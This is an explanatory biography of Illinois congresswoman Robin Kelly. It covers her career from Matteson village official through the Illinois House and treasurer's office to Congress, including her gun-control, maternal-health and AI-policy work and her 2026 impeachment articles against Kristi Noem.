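# Robin Kelly: from Illinois state politics to the US House

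## How did Robin Kelly get from Bradley University to the US House?

Robin Kelly, a Democrat, has represented Illinois's 2nd congressional district in the US House of Representatives since April 2013. She gave up the seat to run for the US Senate, lost the Democratic primary in March 2026, and will leave the House when her term ends in January 2027.

### Peoria and Matteson

Kelly grew up in New York, the daughter of a grocer and a postal worker, and moved to Illinois to attend Bradley University in Peoria. She earned a bachelor's degree in psychology there in 1977 and a master's in counseling in 1982, according to BlackPast's *Kelly, Robin L. (1956– )*. She then directed a crisis nursery from 1984 to 1987, was associate director of a youth shelter until 1990, and directed minority student services at Bradley until 1992, according to *Robin Kelly*, a profile from Iowa State University's Catt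 Center.

From 1992 to 2006, Kelly was director of community affairs for Matteson, a village of about 11,000 people south of Chicago. Matteson's population went from 12% Black in 1980 to 44% Black in 1990, while the number of white residents fell by 31%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How One Illinois Community Is Fighting 'White Flight'*. In the spring of 1995, the village board signed a $37,000 contract with a Chicago marketing firm to attract white home buyers. A local newspaper ran the headline "Matteson Wants Whites Only," and Chicago-area branches of the NAACP objected. Kelly defended the plan, telling the Monitor that the village was not turning Black buyers away, but that "we want everyone looking at Matteson."

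She then completed a doctorate in political science on the program at Northern Illinois University in 2004. In *A preliminary evaluation of the village of Matteson's residential marketing program*, Kelly (2004) asked whether the village had escaped a familiar pattern, in which an all-white suburb integrates for a while and then becomes all Black. She used census data from 1970 to 2000, the village's own survey of new residents and local school district report cards, and compared Matteson with five surrounding communities. She found that some white households would move to a place where they were not the majority, but they tended not to send their children to schools where white pupils were in the minority. She concluded that a municipality could still act against resegregation after its minority population had reached 40%.

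Kelly worked for the village whose program she was assessing, and a survey of people who moved in cannot by itself show that the marketing brought them. Still, the finding about schools was not one the village would have sought for publicity.

### The Illinois House

Kelly entered state politics in 2002, while still on Matteson's staff, by challenging Harold Murphy, a fellow Democrat who had held the 38th district seat in the Illinois House for ten years. She won the primary with 56% of the vote, 10,870 to 8,526, and then took 81% against a Republican in November. Democrats held the majority in the incoming House, with 66 seats to the Republicans' 52, according to the Illinois Legislative Research Unit's *Democrats Sweep State Elections* (2002).

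Her committees dealt with human-services spending, housing and urban development, local government, international trade, paratransit and mass transit, and she was vice chair of the last. Housing and local government were close to her day job. Her achievements as a lawmaker are harder to establish. She later told ABC7 Chicago, in *Race for Illinois State Treasurer heating up* (2010), that she "had legislation helping small businesses with tax incentives," but the ABC7 report gives no bill number or title to check the claim against.

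She won again in 2004 with 86% of the vote, and in 2006 nobody ran against her. In January 2007, at the start of her third term, she resigned to become chief of staff to Alexi Giannoulias, the new state treasurer.

### The treasurer's office and the 2010 race

Robin Kelly was chief of staff to the Illinois treasurer, who invests the state's money. The chief of staff runs the office for the treasurer, supervising employees and carrying out the treasurer's decisions, but has no elected authority. *Full Biography*, from Kelly's congressional office, says the agency managed as much as $17 billion and that Kelly was the first African American woman to be chief of staff in one of the state's constitutional offices. It also credits her with streamlining expenses and "demanding stronger ethical guidelines."

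The office's worst trouble in those years was with Bright Start, a college savings plan. Early reports put the plan's losses at $85 million, but the final count was closer to $150 million. In May 2009, Kelly announced that she would run to succeed Giannoulias, who was leaving to run for the US Senate. Capitol Fax's *Kelly announces bid* (2009) predicted that Bright Start would become an issue unless she and Giannoulias settled it soon.

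Kelly's opponent in the Democratic primary was Justin Oberman, who had helped set up the federal Transportation Security Administration. Kelly told ABC7 that the losses came from one of 21 funds, that the office had worked with the attorney general to get a good settlement, and that the plan had gained 10,000 new enrollees. Oberman compared this to losing only one game when that game was the Super Bowl. Neither he nor ABC7 tied Kelly to any particular decision about the fund. The losses were a political liability for her because she was the office's top aide and was campaigning for promotion on the strength of that job. She won the primary in February 2010, 58% to 42%.

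Two other episodes from that campaign cast some doubt on the claim about ethical guidelines. In August 2010 the treasurer's office published a newsletter on financial education that contained almost nothing about the treasurer. Rich Miller, who writes Capitol Fax, counted five pictures of Kelly in its four pages. In *Strike two*, Miller (2010) treated the newsletter as the office's second case of mixing state business with politics, after it had opened satellite offices shortly before the election.

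The other episode became public only in February 2013, when Kelly was running for Congress. ChiGov's *Auditor*, relaying a Chicago Tribune report, describes an internal audit of her time records from August 2009 to December 2010. Kelly had asked for time off 107 times. The rules required a supervisor's approval, but someone who reported to Kelly had approved 82% of the requests, and she had submitted many of them after taking the time. The auditor, Barbara Ringler, thought Kelly "could come and go as she pleased without consequence." Ringler also thought the calendars had been repeatedly approved and reversed to make them add up to a 35-hour week. The office's inspector general recommended discipline. Giannoulias took no action, on the ground that Kelly had already resigned.

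Kelly rejected the findings. "I'm an ethical person," she told reporters (ABC7 Chicago, *Robin Kelly faces questions as 2nd District primary approaches*, 2013). She said she might have made a mistake, but that she had turned in her time sheets and docked her own pay. Her response answers the suspicion that the state paid her for hours she spent campaigning, but not the audit's clearest point, that her own subordinate had approved most of her absences. Neither outlet reported a finding that the state had overpaid her.

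In November 2010 Kelly lost the general election to Dan Rutherford, a Republican state senator, by 49.7% to 45.3%. The gap was about 161,000 votes, more than the Green candidate received. Kelly carried six of the state's 102 counties. She won 62% in Cook County, which contains Chicago, and no more than 52% in any of the other five.

Toni Preckwinkle, the president of the Cook County board, then appointed Kelly as the county's chief administrative officer. The official congressional biography, which Infinite Women's *Robin Kelly* reprints, gives 2010 as her starting year, while Bradley University's *Making HERstory* (2021) and the Catt Center give 2011. The audit covers her absences from the treasurer's office through December 2010, so a move around the New Year would fit either date.

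### An open seat in Congress

US Representative Jesse Jackson Jr., who had held his seat since the 1990s, resigned on November 21, 2012, weeks after winning another term. He later pleaded guilty to spending hundreds of thousands of dollars of campaign money on himself. Governor Pat Quinn set the primaries for a special election to fill the seat for February 26, 2013, which gave candidates about three months to make themselves known. The general election followed on April 9, after the legislature changed the law to allow it on the same day as municipal elections.

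The 2nd district covers part of Chicago's South Side, the suburbs to the south in Cook and Will counties, and Kankakee County, much of it farmland. Most of its residents were Black, and Democrats dominated it so heavily that the party's nomination "all but assures" the seat, according to Northern Public Radio's *Kelly Wins Democratic Primary For Jackson's Congressional Seat* (2013). A candidate could win the Democratic primary by finishing first, even without a majority.

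That rule gave Debbie Halvorson a chance. She had represented a neighboring district in the House from 2009 to 2011 and had won 29% of the vote against Jackson in the 2012 primary. She was the only white candidate among the leading Democrats. The others included Kelly, Chicago alderman Anthony Beale, and state senators Toi Hutchinson, Napoleon Harris and Donne Trotter. If Black voters split their votes among the others, a quarter of the total vote might be enough for Halvorson to win.

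Gun control gave Kelly a way to stand out. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, and in January Hadiya Pendleton, a Chicago teenager, was shot dead. In Shaw Local News Network's *2026 Election Questionnaire* (2026), Kelly cited both shootings as the background to her first run for Congress. She supported a ban on assault weapons and Halvorson opposed one, according to BlackAmericaWeb's *Anti Gun Democrat Shoo In to Replace Jackson Jr* (2013). Halvorson also had an "A" rating from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights lobby, from her time in Congress.

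The disagreement drew in Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, and his super PAC, Independence USA. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate. Bloomberg's committee attacked Halvorson over guns, also attacked Hutchinson, and endorsed Kelly in mid-February. HuffPost's *Robin Kelly Illinois Election Win Aided By Big Bloomberg Spending* put the committee's spending at more than $2.2 million, and CBS News' *Pro-gun control candidate wins Ill. House primary* put it at $2.3 million. HuffPost found that a single outside group had spent more in only nine House races in the 2012 election.

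No candidate could match Bloomberg's spending. Kelly's campaign spent about $608,000 over two reporting periods that ended on March 20, little more than a quarter of that amount, according to ProPublica's *Robin Kelly For Congress PRE-SPECIAL Filings*. Halvorson raised only about $100,000, Schaper reported for NPR.

Meanwhile, three of Kelly's rivals dropped out and backed her. Trotter left in late December, Harris at the end of January, and Hutchinson on February 17, nine days before the vote. WTKR's *Candidate backed by Bloomberg wins Democratic primary in Chicago* (2013) attributes Hutchinson's exit to the super PAC's commercials and to concern that she and Kelly would split the Black vote.

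| Date (2013) | Poll or count | Kelly | Halvorson | Hutchinson | Beale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 3–7 | Kelly campaign poll | 15% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| January 8–10 | Hutchinson campaign poll | 8% | 16% | 12% | 5% |
| February 4–5 | Kelly campaign poll | 26% | 22% | 20% | 10% |
| February 26 | Primary result | 53.3% | 25.1% | withdrawn | 11.1% |

Kelly won 31,079 votes to Halvorson's 14,650. Press reports from that night give her about 52%, because that count still included some 1,600 votes for Hutchinson, whose name remained on the ballot. In her victory speech, Kelly told the NRA that "their days of holding our country hostage are coming to an end."

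### Why she won

Contemporary accounts offer three explanations: Bloomberg's advertising, the support of leading Democrats, and the departure of her rivals. These are hard to separate because the advertising and the Democrats' support helped cause her rivals to leave.

The first reason to credit the advertising is its volume in a small election. A snowstorm and a lack of interest kept turnout low, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Primary election winner calls it victory for gun control forces*, and the super PAC spent nearly $40 for every Democratic vote. Kelly also needed the publicity more than Halvorson did, since she began the race with little name recognition. One Kelly voter, Sharita Thornton, told Schaper that she would never have known about the candidate without an ad in the mail. Jessica Taylor, an analyst at the nonpartisan Rothenberg Political Report, told WTKR there was "no question"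 that Bloomberg's money had an outsized effect.

Yet the advertising seems to have done little damage to its main target, Halvorson, who had 25% in Kelly's poll in early January and 25% on primary day. In the comments on *A few thoughts about the CD2 race* (Miller, 2013), the pollster Dave Fako argued that Halvorson's support had a floor as well as a ceiling, and that she finished about where she was always going to. He thought the money mattered most because it drove Hutchinson out of the race and left Kelly with no serious rival for the remaining votes.

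Fako tried to estimate the result with a full field. He gave Hutchinson 12%, Trotter 12% and Harris 8%, based partly on polling, and assumed that most of those 32 points would have come from Kelly. He thought she might still have won, but with under 30%, and he suspected a different outcome. A rough calculation from his numbers, with Beale's share fixed, puts Kelly behind Halvorson only if more than about nine-tenths of the 32 points come from Kelly rather than Halvorson. That is possible in a race that divided largely along racial lines, but it is a strict condition. On these figures, the smaller field turned a close race into a large win for Kelly and may also have changed the winner.

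Miller put more weight on the voters. Many of his readers had expected the Black vote to split and let Halvorson win. He replied that Black wards in Chicago nearly always have the highest turnout, and that their voters had followed the race closely enough to settle on one candidate. Kelly took more than half the vote even in Beale's 9th Ward. Beale blamed money for his defeat. Miller thought Beale had run a terrible campaign and was almost certain he would have lost even without Bloomberg's intervention. Miller's polls showed Kelly far ahead in the last days. He had declined to publish a rival poll, taken on February 17–19, that had Halvorson ahead by 21% to 17%.

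Kelly's own poll showed her leading by February 5, before Bloomberg's committee endorsed her and before Hutchinson withdrew. This suggests that the late money went to a candidate who was already gaining support. It does not prove that she would have won without help, because campaigns choose which of their polls to release and the attacks on Halvorson may already have had some effect by then.

The endorsements probably influenced other politicians more than voters. Representatives Danny Davis, Bobby Rush and Jan Schakowsky endorsed Kelly between February 11 and 13, after she had taken the lead in her own polling. The Hill's *Gun control supporter wins Dem primary for Jackson Jr. House seat* reported that this institutional support helped persuade several Black candidates to leave the race. Unnamed sources told the paper that Chicago's mayor, Rahm Emanuel, had worked quietly to clear the field.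 Kelly's campaign chairwoman, Cheryl Whitaker, was a close friend of the Obamas. Trotter and Harris had both withdrawn before the super PAC endorsed anyone, so it is difficult to credit Bloomberg with all the withdrawals. Hutchinson's withdrawal mattered most, and the advertising and the pressure to unite both pushed her toward it.

Kelly easily won the general election on April 9, beating the Republican nominee, Paul McKinley, by 70.7% to 22.1%. McKinley, a community activist who had served time for robbery, had won his own primary with 955 votes. Kelly's support was concentrated in Cook County, where she took 82%. McKinley finished narrowly ahead of her in Will County and won Kankakee County by nine points. Kelly took the oath of office on April 11.

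## What did she do with her committee posts in Congress?

Democrats held the House majority for only four of Kelly's nearly fourteen years there, from January 2019 to January 2023. The majority party chairs every committee and decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, so for most of her House career Kelly needed Republican help to advance any legislation.

| Years | Committees | Subcommittees and posts |
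|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Oversight; Science, Space and Technology | Economic Growth, Job Creation and Regulatory Affairs; National Security; Research and Technology |
| 2015–16 | Oversight; Foreign Affairs | Ranking member, Information Technology; National Security; Western Hemisphere; Terrorism, Nonproliferation and Trade |
| 2017–18 | Oversight; Foreign Affairs | Ranking member, Information Technology |
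| 2019–20 | Energy and Commerce; Oversight | Health; Energy; Consumer Protection and Commerce |
| 2021–22 | Energy and Commerce; Oversight | Vice chair of Energy and Commerce; Health; Communications and Technology; Consumer Protection and Commerce; Civil Rights and Civil Liberties |
| 2023–24 | Energy and Commerce | Health, among others |
| 2025–26 | Energy and Commerce | Health; Communications and Technology; Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade |

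The Oversight Committee investigates federal agencies by questioning officials and pressing for documents, but most big legislation goes to other committees. The Science Committee handles NASA and other federal research. Kelly left it in January 2015 for Foreign Affairs, which deals with diplomacy and foreign aid. Her spokesman said the new seat suited a "world-class city with global appeal," according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Rep. Robin Kelly joins House Foreign Affairs Committee*.

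That same month she became ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on Oversight's Information Technology subcommittee. A ranking member speaks first for her party, directs its staff and invites some of the witnesses, but the chair controls the agenda. The chair was Will Hurd, a Texas Republican. The two got on well enough for Hurd to join her at a hearing on cybersecurity in Chicago in July 2016, and they later held hearings on artificial intelligence.

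Energy and Commerce, which Kelly joined in January 2019, was the more important assignment because it writes much of the law on health and consumer products. She gave up Foreign Affairs. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported at the time that she needed a waiver to stay on Oversight, which she left in January 2023. Democrats on Energy and Commerce elected her vice chair for 2021 and 2022. The vice chair presides when the chairman is away, but the post brings more status than power. Kelly also co-chairs the House Democratic Steering and Policy Committee, the party body that assigns Democrats to committees.

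### Guns

The House Judiciary Committee, on which Kelly has never served, handles federal criminal law and therefore most gun legislation. Her first bill in Congress, the Improving Gun Safety Standards Act, would instead have let the Consumer Product Safety Commission set safety standards for guns, as it does for bicycles and cribs. Federal law specifically excludes firearms from the commission's authority.

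In June 2014 she published the *2014 Kelly Report*, an anthology of more than 60 pages on gun violence. It reprints research, including work by the University of Chicago Crime Lab on shootings of school-age children and by two Johns Hopkins University researchers on gun trafficking. It also contains short commentaries from politicians and campaigners, followed by recommendations. According to Kelly's summary, more than 100,000 people were shot each year, over 30,000 of them fatally. Black Americans were 13% of the population and 55% of gun murder victims, while in mostly white communities the great majority of gun deaths were suicides.

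The report's main legal point was a gap in background checks, which the Brady Act of 1993 requires only when the seller is in the business of selling guns. Kelly gave the example of Zina Daniel, a Wisconsin woman who had a restraining order against her ex-husband. He could not legally buy a gun, but in 2012 he bought one from a private seller he found online, who did not have to run a check, and killed her and two other women.

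The report endorsed ten bills before Congress. One would have extended background checks to private sales, and another revived the federal ban on assault weapons. Three were Kelly's own: the consumer-safety bill, a bill to bar stalkers and people convicted of violent misdemeanors from buying guns, and a bill requiring the Surgeon General to report every year on gun violence and public health. The report also urged states to let families ask a court to remove guns from a dangerous relative, and to repeal "stand your ground" laws, which allow people to use deadly force without first trying to retreat.

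At the report's Chicago launch, Kelly said it was "not anti-gun" (Cox, 2014, *Background Checks on Gun Sales, Other Reforms Needed*). She hoped that people on both sides would find proposals they could support. The contributors included the Brady Campaign and Mayors Against Illegal Guns, but no gun-rights group. The report is therefore more useful as a collection of arguments for stricter laws than as a neutral inquiry.

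Kelly's report on gun violence claimed only to be the first collaboration of its kind between members of Congress, gun-safety advocates and academics. Her official House biography overstates this by calling it "the first-ever Congressional analysis" of the gun violence epidemic. The report came from one member's office, and no committee adopted it. The House Democrats' task force on gun violence had already published a set of policy principles in February 2013, and its chairman, Mike Thompson, contributed to Kelly's report.

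None of Kelly's three bills has become law, though she has reintroduced them repeatedly. In February 2026 she was again proposing consumer safety standards for guns. *Robin Kelly's Top Accomplishments*, a list from her campaign, Robin for Senate, also says she planned and led the June 2016 sit-in on the House floor with John Lewis, the Georgia congressman and civil rights leader. The protest halted House business for about a day, but Republican leaders did not allow the votes on gun bills that Democrats demanded.

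Kelly's best claim to having changed gun law concerns straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for someone else, often someone who could not pass a background check. In March 2021 she introduced the *Prevent Gun Trafficking Act* (2021) with eight Democratic cosponsors. According to the text on Bill Sponsor, the bill proposed making it a crime to buy a gun from a licensed dealer for a third party, or to get someone else to do so, with a maximum sentence of ten years. It exempted gifts within a family unless the buyer had reason to expect a crime.

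On June 8, 2022, two weeks after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the House passed a package of bills, the Protecting Our Kids Act. The H-F Chronicle, a local paper in Kelly's district, reported that her bill was one of the eight in it. The Senate did not pass it. A bipartisan group of senators instead wrote a narrower bill, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which President Joe Biden signed on June 25.

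Kelly voted for it and told the House that "elements of my bill" were in it (Kelly, in her floor speech). The law did cover the same subject as her bill. It created two federal offenses, straw purchasing and trafficking, and the first has the same section number in the criminal code that her bill would have used. But the wording came from elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024) identifies the trafficking provisions as the Stop Illegal Trafficking in Firearms Act. Senators Patrick Leahy, Susan Collins and Dick Durbin had introduced a bill of that name in 2021. Leahy and Collins had one as early as 2017, when the gun-control group founded by former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords praised it in *ARS Applauds Bipartisan Senate Bill To Combat Gun Trafficking* (2017).

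Kelly's bill would have banned buying a gun for anyone else, with some exceptions. The 2022 law applies only if the buyer knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the other person is barred from having a gun, plans to use it in a serious crime, or intends to pass it to someone who is barred or plans such a crime. Violations of the 2022 law are harder to prove, but the maximum sentence is longer, at 15 years and in some cases 25.

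The same law gave states money for court orders removing guns from dangerous people, and it extended some restrictions on domestic abusers to people who abuse dating partners. Kelly had recommended both in her 2014 report, as had many other advocates. Her campaign now says the law includes provisions "relating to" her bills, which is a fair description.

### Maternal health

Kelly sat on a House committee that writes health law. Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for about four in ten US births. Until 2021, a woman who qualified because she was pregnant could lose her coverage 60 days after giving birth, although many pregnancy-related deaths happen later.

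In 2018 Kelly introduced the MOMMA Act, which combined a full year of coverage with better data on maternal deaths and new standards for emergency care. In 2019 she introduced a narrower bill, the Helping MOMS Act, which would let states offer the full year. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved that bill and the House passed it in September 2020, but the Senate did not take it up.

The change became law six months later, in the American Rescue Plan Act, the Covid relief package that Biden signed in March 2021. The act let states extend coverage to a year. This option opened in April 2022 and was due to expire after five years, but Congress made it permanent in the spending law of December 2022. Illinois had already won federal approval for its own extension in April 2021. By 2025 every state except Arkansas and Wisconsin had adopted the longer coverage.

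Kelly's campaign wrongly says in its list of accomplishments that she passed the extension "in the Build Back Better Act." That was a separate bill that would have required every state to provide the full year. It passed the House in November 2021 but died in the Senate. Kelly was more accurate in Capitol News Illinois' *Robin Kelly, Candidate for U.S. Senate in Illinois, responds to questionnaire* (2026), where she wrote that she "was able to pass into law" an extension from 60 days to one year, but she did not mention that states could decline it.

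Kelly did more than most members to bring about the Medicaid extension. She had introduced the idea as a bill and carried a version through the House before the relief package existed, and she was vice chair of the committee that drafted the package's Medicaid provisions. But the extension passed as part of a $1.9 trillion bill that Democrats approved for many other reasons, and other lawmakers and medical groups had also been pressing for it. She deserves a large share of the credit for having the policy ready, but a smaller share for its passage.

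Kelly also says she introduced the first comprehensive maternal health bill in Congress. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as comprehensive. Lucille Roybal-Allard, a California Democrat, introduced a broad maternity-care bill in 2010 that covered research, public education and shortages of maternity staff. Kelly's bill focused more directly on preventing deaths.

Her later maternity bills have had less success. Kelly and five others, including Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican and doctor, led a bill to renew federal support for the state committees that review maternal deaths. The House passed it in March 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress. More recently she introduced the WELLS Act, on safe discharge from hospitals and birthing centers. She named it after Mercedes Wells, a constituent who gave birth in a truck after a hospital had sent her away.

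### Which bills became law

Five of the bills that Kelly's campaign lists as "passed" became law with her as sponsor. The campaign uses the word loosely, and it can mean that a committee, the House or all of Congress approved a bill.

| Bill | What it does | Campaign's date | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected Government Act | Makes new federal websites work on phones | 2018 | January 2018 |
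| Action for Dental Health Act | Funds dental care in underserved areas | 2018 | December 2018 |
| Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act | Sets security standards for connected devices the government buys | 2018 | December 2020 |
| Orange Book Transparency Act | Tightens the federal list of drug patents | 2019 | January 2021 |
| Reese's Law | Sets safety rules for button batteries, which children can swallow | 2021 | August 2022 |

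The campaign's dates for the last three laws are one to two years early and seem to be when Kelly first worked on the bills or when the House passed them. The first two passed a Republican Congress before Kelly joined Energy and Commerce, so her success did not depend entirely on her committee posts. All five are fairly technical measures that did not divide the parties the way gun control does.

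The list leaves out a sixth law, signed by Biden in September 2023, which opened the national organ transplant network to more contractors. Kelly introduced the bill with Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican and heart surgeon. Her bill to renew the dental program passed the House on July 20, 2026, according to her office's *Reps. Kelly, Simpson Celebrate House Passage of Bipartisan Action for Dental Health* (2026).

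The campaign also says she passed legislation to establish a national park in Pullman, a historic neighborhood on Chicago's South Side. President Barack Obama had already used his own authority to make the site a national monument in 2015, and Congress made it a national historical park in December 2022.

### The articles against Kristi Noem

Kelly's most prominent act in her last term needed no committee post. On January 7, 2026, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot dead Renee Good, a US citizen, in her car in Minneapolis. A week later Kelly filed articles of impeachment against Kristi Noem, whose Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes ICE. The resolution, *Impeaching Kristi Lynn Arnold Noem, Secretary of Homeland Security* (2026), made three charges:

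- **Obstruction of Congress.** Noem's department had turned members of Congress away from immigration detention sites, or demanded seven days' notice, although a spending law guarantees them entry without notice. It had also withheld money that Congress had approved for shelter programs.
- **Violation of public trust.** Noem had directed agents to make arrests without warrants and to use violence. Most of the examples came from Chicago, including a raid on a South Shore apartment building in September 2025 in which agents led citizens out in zip ties.
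- **Self-dealing.** Noem had avoided competitive bidding on a $200 million advertising campaign, and some of the work had gone to a company run by the husband of a senior DHS official.

The first charge is the best documented because it quotes the spending law and cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the department had illegally withheld funds. The second is based partly on a federal judge's finding that ICE had arrested 22 people in violation of a court settlement. The third depends more on inference about Noem's motives.

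Kelly filed articles of impeachment against Kristi Noem with 80 cosponsors, including Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of her opponents in the Senate primary. The number reached 100 within a week, 162 on January 27, and 187 of the 213 House Democrats by early March. DHS called the effort "silly" and said its supporters should focus on crime in their districts, according to Axios' *House Democrats' support for impeaching Kristi Noem is exploding* (2026).

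Some Democrats had doubts too, mainly about tactics. Before she signed on, Susie Lee of Nevada argued privately against forcing a vote, as Axios reported in *Three quarters of House Dems now back Noem's impeachment* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, avoided the question for weeks. On January 27 he said that Democrats would begin impeachment proceedings unless President Donald Trump fired Noem. Kelly could have forced a vote on her own at any time, but had not said whether she would. Without Republican support, the vote would almost certainly have failed.

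Trump fired Noem on March 5, twelve days before the Senate primary. In her office's *Rep. Kelly on President Trump firing Noem* (2026), Kelly said he did so "because he knew Congress was going to remove her." Her claim is doubtful because no Republican had cosponsored the impeachment articles, Republicans controlled both chambers, and removal would have taken two-thirds of the Senate. The campaign against Noem may have made her more of a burden to Trump, but Kelly offered no evidence that it was the deciding factor. The resolution's last recorded action is its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Kelly filed it, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

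## What has she done and said about artificial intelligence?

Kelly said in 2020 that artificial intelligence had not been "high on my list" before she became ranking member of the Information Technology subcommittee. Its Republican chairman, Will Hurd, was a former CIA officer who followed technology closely. Kelly said he had the "30,000 foot view" and she had the "2000 foot view of the everyday person," according to the transcript of the Bipartisan Policy Center's *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020).

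### The 2018 hearings

The subcommittee held three hearings on AI in 2018, beginning in February. The witnesses included researchers, federal officials and executives from the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, also testified.

Kelly later told the House that she and Hurd had held "the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence" (Kelly (2020), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*), but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had chaired one more than a year earlier, on November 30, 2016 (Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016)). His witnesses included a cofounder of OpenAI, and his office described the hearing as the first in Congress "focused solely on artificial intelligence" (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*).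 A few months before her speech, Kelly had said only that her own hearing was "somewhere close" to the first.

Her inquiry with Hurd went beyond a single hearing and ended in written recommendations. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), a white paper published that September, dealt with four problems: jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use.

On jobs, they cited both an Oxford University estimate that 47% of US employment was at risk and a finding that about 14% of jobs in developed countries faced a high risk of automation. They did not choose between the two, but concluded that the future of work was uncertain and that governments should spend more on education and retraining.

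On bias, Hurd and Kelly cited an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into software that some judges used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had labeled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Hurd and Kelly recommended that any government agency using AI for important decisions about people should make sure the algorithms were "accountable and inspectable." Charles Isbell, a witness from Georgia Tech, had argued that outsiders should be able to examine both the data that goes into such a system and its decisions.

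On malicious use, they described AI-assisted cyberattacks, faked videos of public figures, and an experiment in which a few stickers made self-driving cars misread stop signs. In response, they recommended little beyond preparing for such harms.

They were also cautious about regulation. They cited the government's hands-off treatment of the internet in the 1990s as a model, and wanted agencies to check whether existing law already covered a risk before writing new rules. They wrote that an agreed way of measuring the safety of AI products should come first. Their main request was for more federal research money.

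The paper's examples all concerned "narrow" AI, systems built for one kind of task, because witnesses had said that more general systems were still underdeveloped. The paper therefore offers little guidance on the general-purpose models now at the center of the policy debate.

### Four papers with a think tank

In October 2019 Hurd announced that he and Kelly would work on a national AI strategy with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The center held about half a dozen meetings and heard from more than 80 organizations and individuals. It then published four papers in the summer of 2020, two of them with other research groups.

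The center wrote the papers in consultation with the two members of Congress. Its *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* thanks Hurd and Kelly for guidance throughout the drafting, and nine companies for funding, including Amazon and Palantir, which both sell AI services to the government. The funding does not show that the sponsors shaped the recommendations, but it is relevant to the papers' preference for voluntary standards.

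Kelly led the discussion of jobs, the subject of the first paper, in which the Bipartisan Policy Center (2020) made 25 recommendations. One was to let students use Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, for a wide range of job-training programs. Another was to create Lifelong Learning Accounts, somewhat like retirement accounts, which workers and employers would both pay into and workers would spend on training. Kelly said the aim was to stop technology from widening the "have-have not divide," according to National Journal's *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020).

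In August 2020 she tied this to her own district, saying that the Chicago area had about 20,000 open jobs for which employers could not find qualified people, and that 40% of people in the rural part of her district could not get online. She also liked Hurd's idea that companies lend technical experts to the government for a couple of years, since the government could not match what companies pay.

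*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a paper by the Bipartisan Policy Center and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that competition with China and Russia could push armed forces to deploy poorly understood systems, leading to accidents or unintended escalation. It recommended strict export controls to keep sensitive AI technology from China, and selective cooperation with both countries.

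The research paper requested the most money. It called on Congress to double federal AI research spending immediately and raise it to $25 billion a year by 2025, according to ASME's *U.S. Representatives Release Report Calling for Increased Federal Support for Artificial Intelligence*. The ethics paper, published on August 25, recommended a federal privacy law and funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to develop voluntary standards on bias. In *AI and Ethics*, the center also proposed that regulators build on existing rules and adjust them to the risk of each use of AI.

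Hurd said he had learned from working with Kelly that if the law forbids a bank teller to discriminate over a home loan, it also forbids an algorithm to do so.

### The House resolution

In September 2020 Hurd and Kelly gathered the recommendations into a concurrent resolution containing 78 actions, according to FedScoop's *Hurd, Kelly make final push to create a national AI strategy*. Three Republicans and three Democrats joined them as cosponsors. Both the House and the Senate must agree to a concurrent resolution. Hurd was retiring in January and hoped it would pass in the weeks after the November election.

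H. Res. 1250, a version that needed only the House's approval, followed on December 4. Four days later Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked the House to release it from six committees and consider it at once. Nobody objected, and the House adopted it without a recorded vote (Congressional Record, 2020). The lack of objection doesn't show how many members had read the resolution or felt strongly about it.

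H. Res. 1250 is a simple resolution, a statement by one chamber of Congress. It does not go to the Senate or the president, and it does not have the force of law, so it cannot spend money or bind federal agencies or companies. It can put the House's opinion on record and give the sponsors of later bills something to cite. Hurd preferred to start this way because AI fell under so many committees that a bill covering all of it would have been very hard to pass. He planned to turn the recommendations into separate, narrow bills.

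The House endorsed five principles: global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research, and a commitment to ethics, fairness and privacy. MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* again gave the number of actions as 78, though the adopted text contains about 50 separate recommendations. The more specific ones include setting up crisis communications with China and Russia to reduce the risk of accidental escalation involving AI, and making affordable graphics processors, the chips used to train AI systems, more available in rural areas.

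In H. Res. 1250, most of the four papers' costly proposals disappeared or became vaguer. The House favored more spending on AI research but did not include the doubling or the $25 billion target. It did not mention Pell Grants, and it praised lifelong learning without proposing accounts to pay for it. Kelly told the House that the country "needs a national strategy now." The resolution set out principles for such a strategy but left others to decide the budget, deadlines and division of work.

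### What became law

Congress has acted on several of the ideas that Hurd and Kelly promoted.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Make non-sensitive government data public | The OPEN Government Data Act became law in January 2019 |
| Spend more on AI research | The defense act for fiscal 2021 authorized billions of dollars |
| Consider a national computing resource for researchers | The same act created a task force to plan one |
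| Develop voluntary standards for AI | The same act told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, which came out in January 2023 |
| Advance federal privacy protections | A House committee approved a bill in 2022, but the full House never voted on it |

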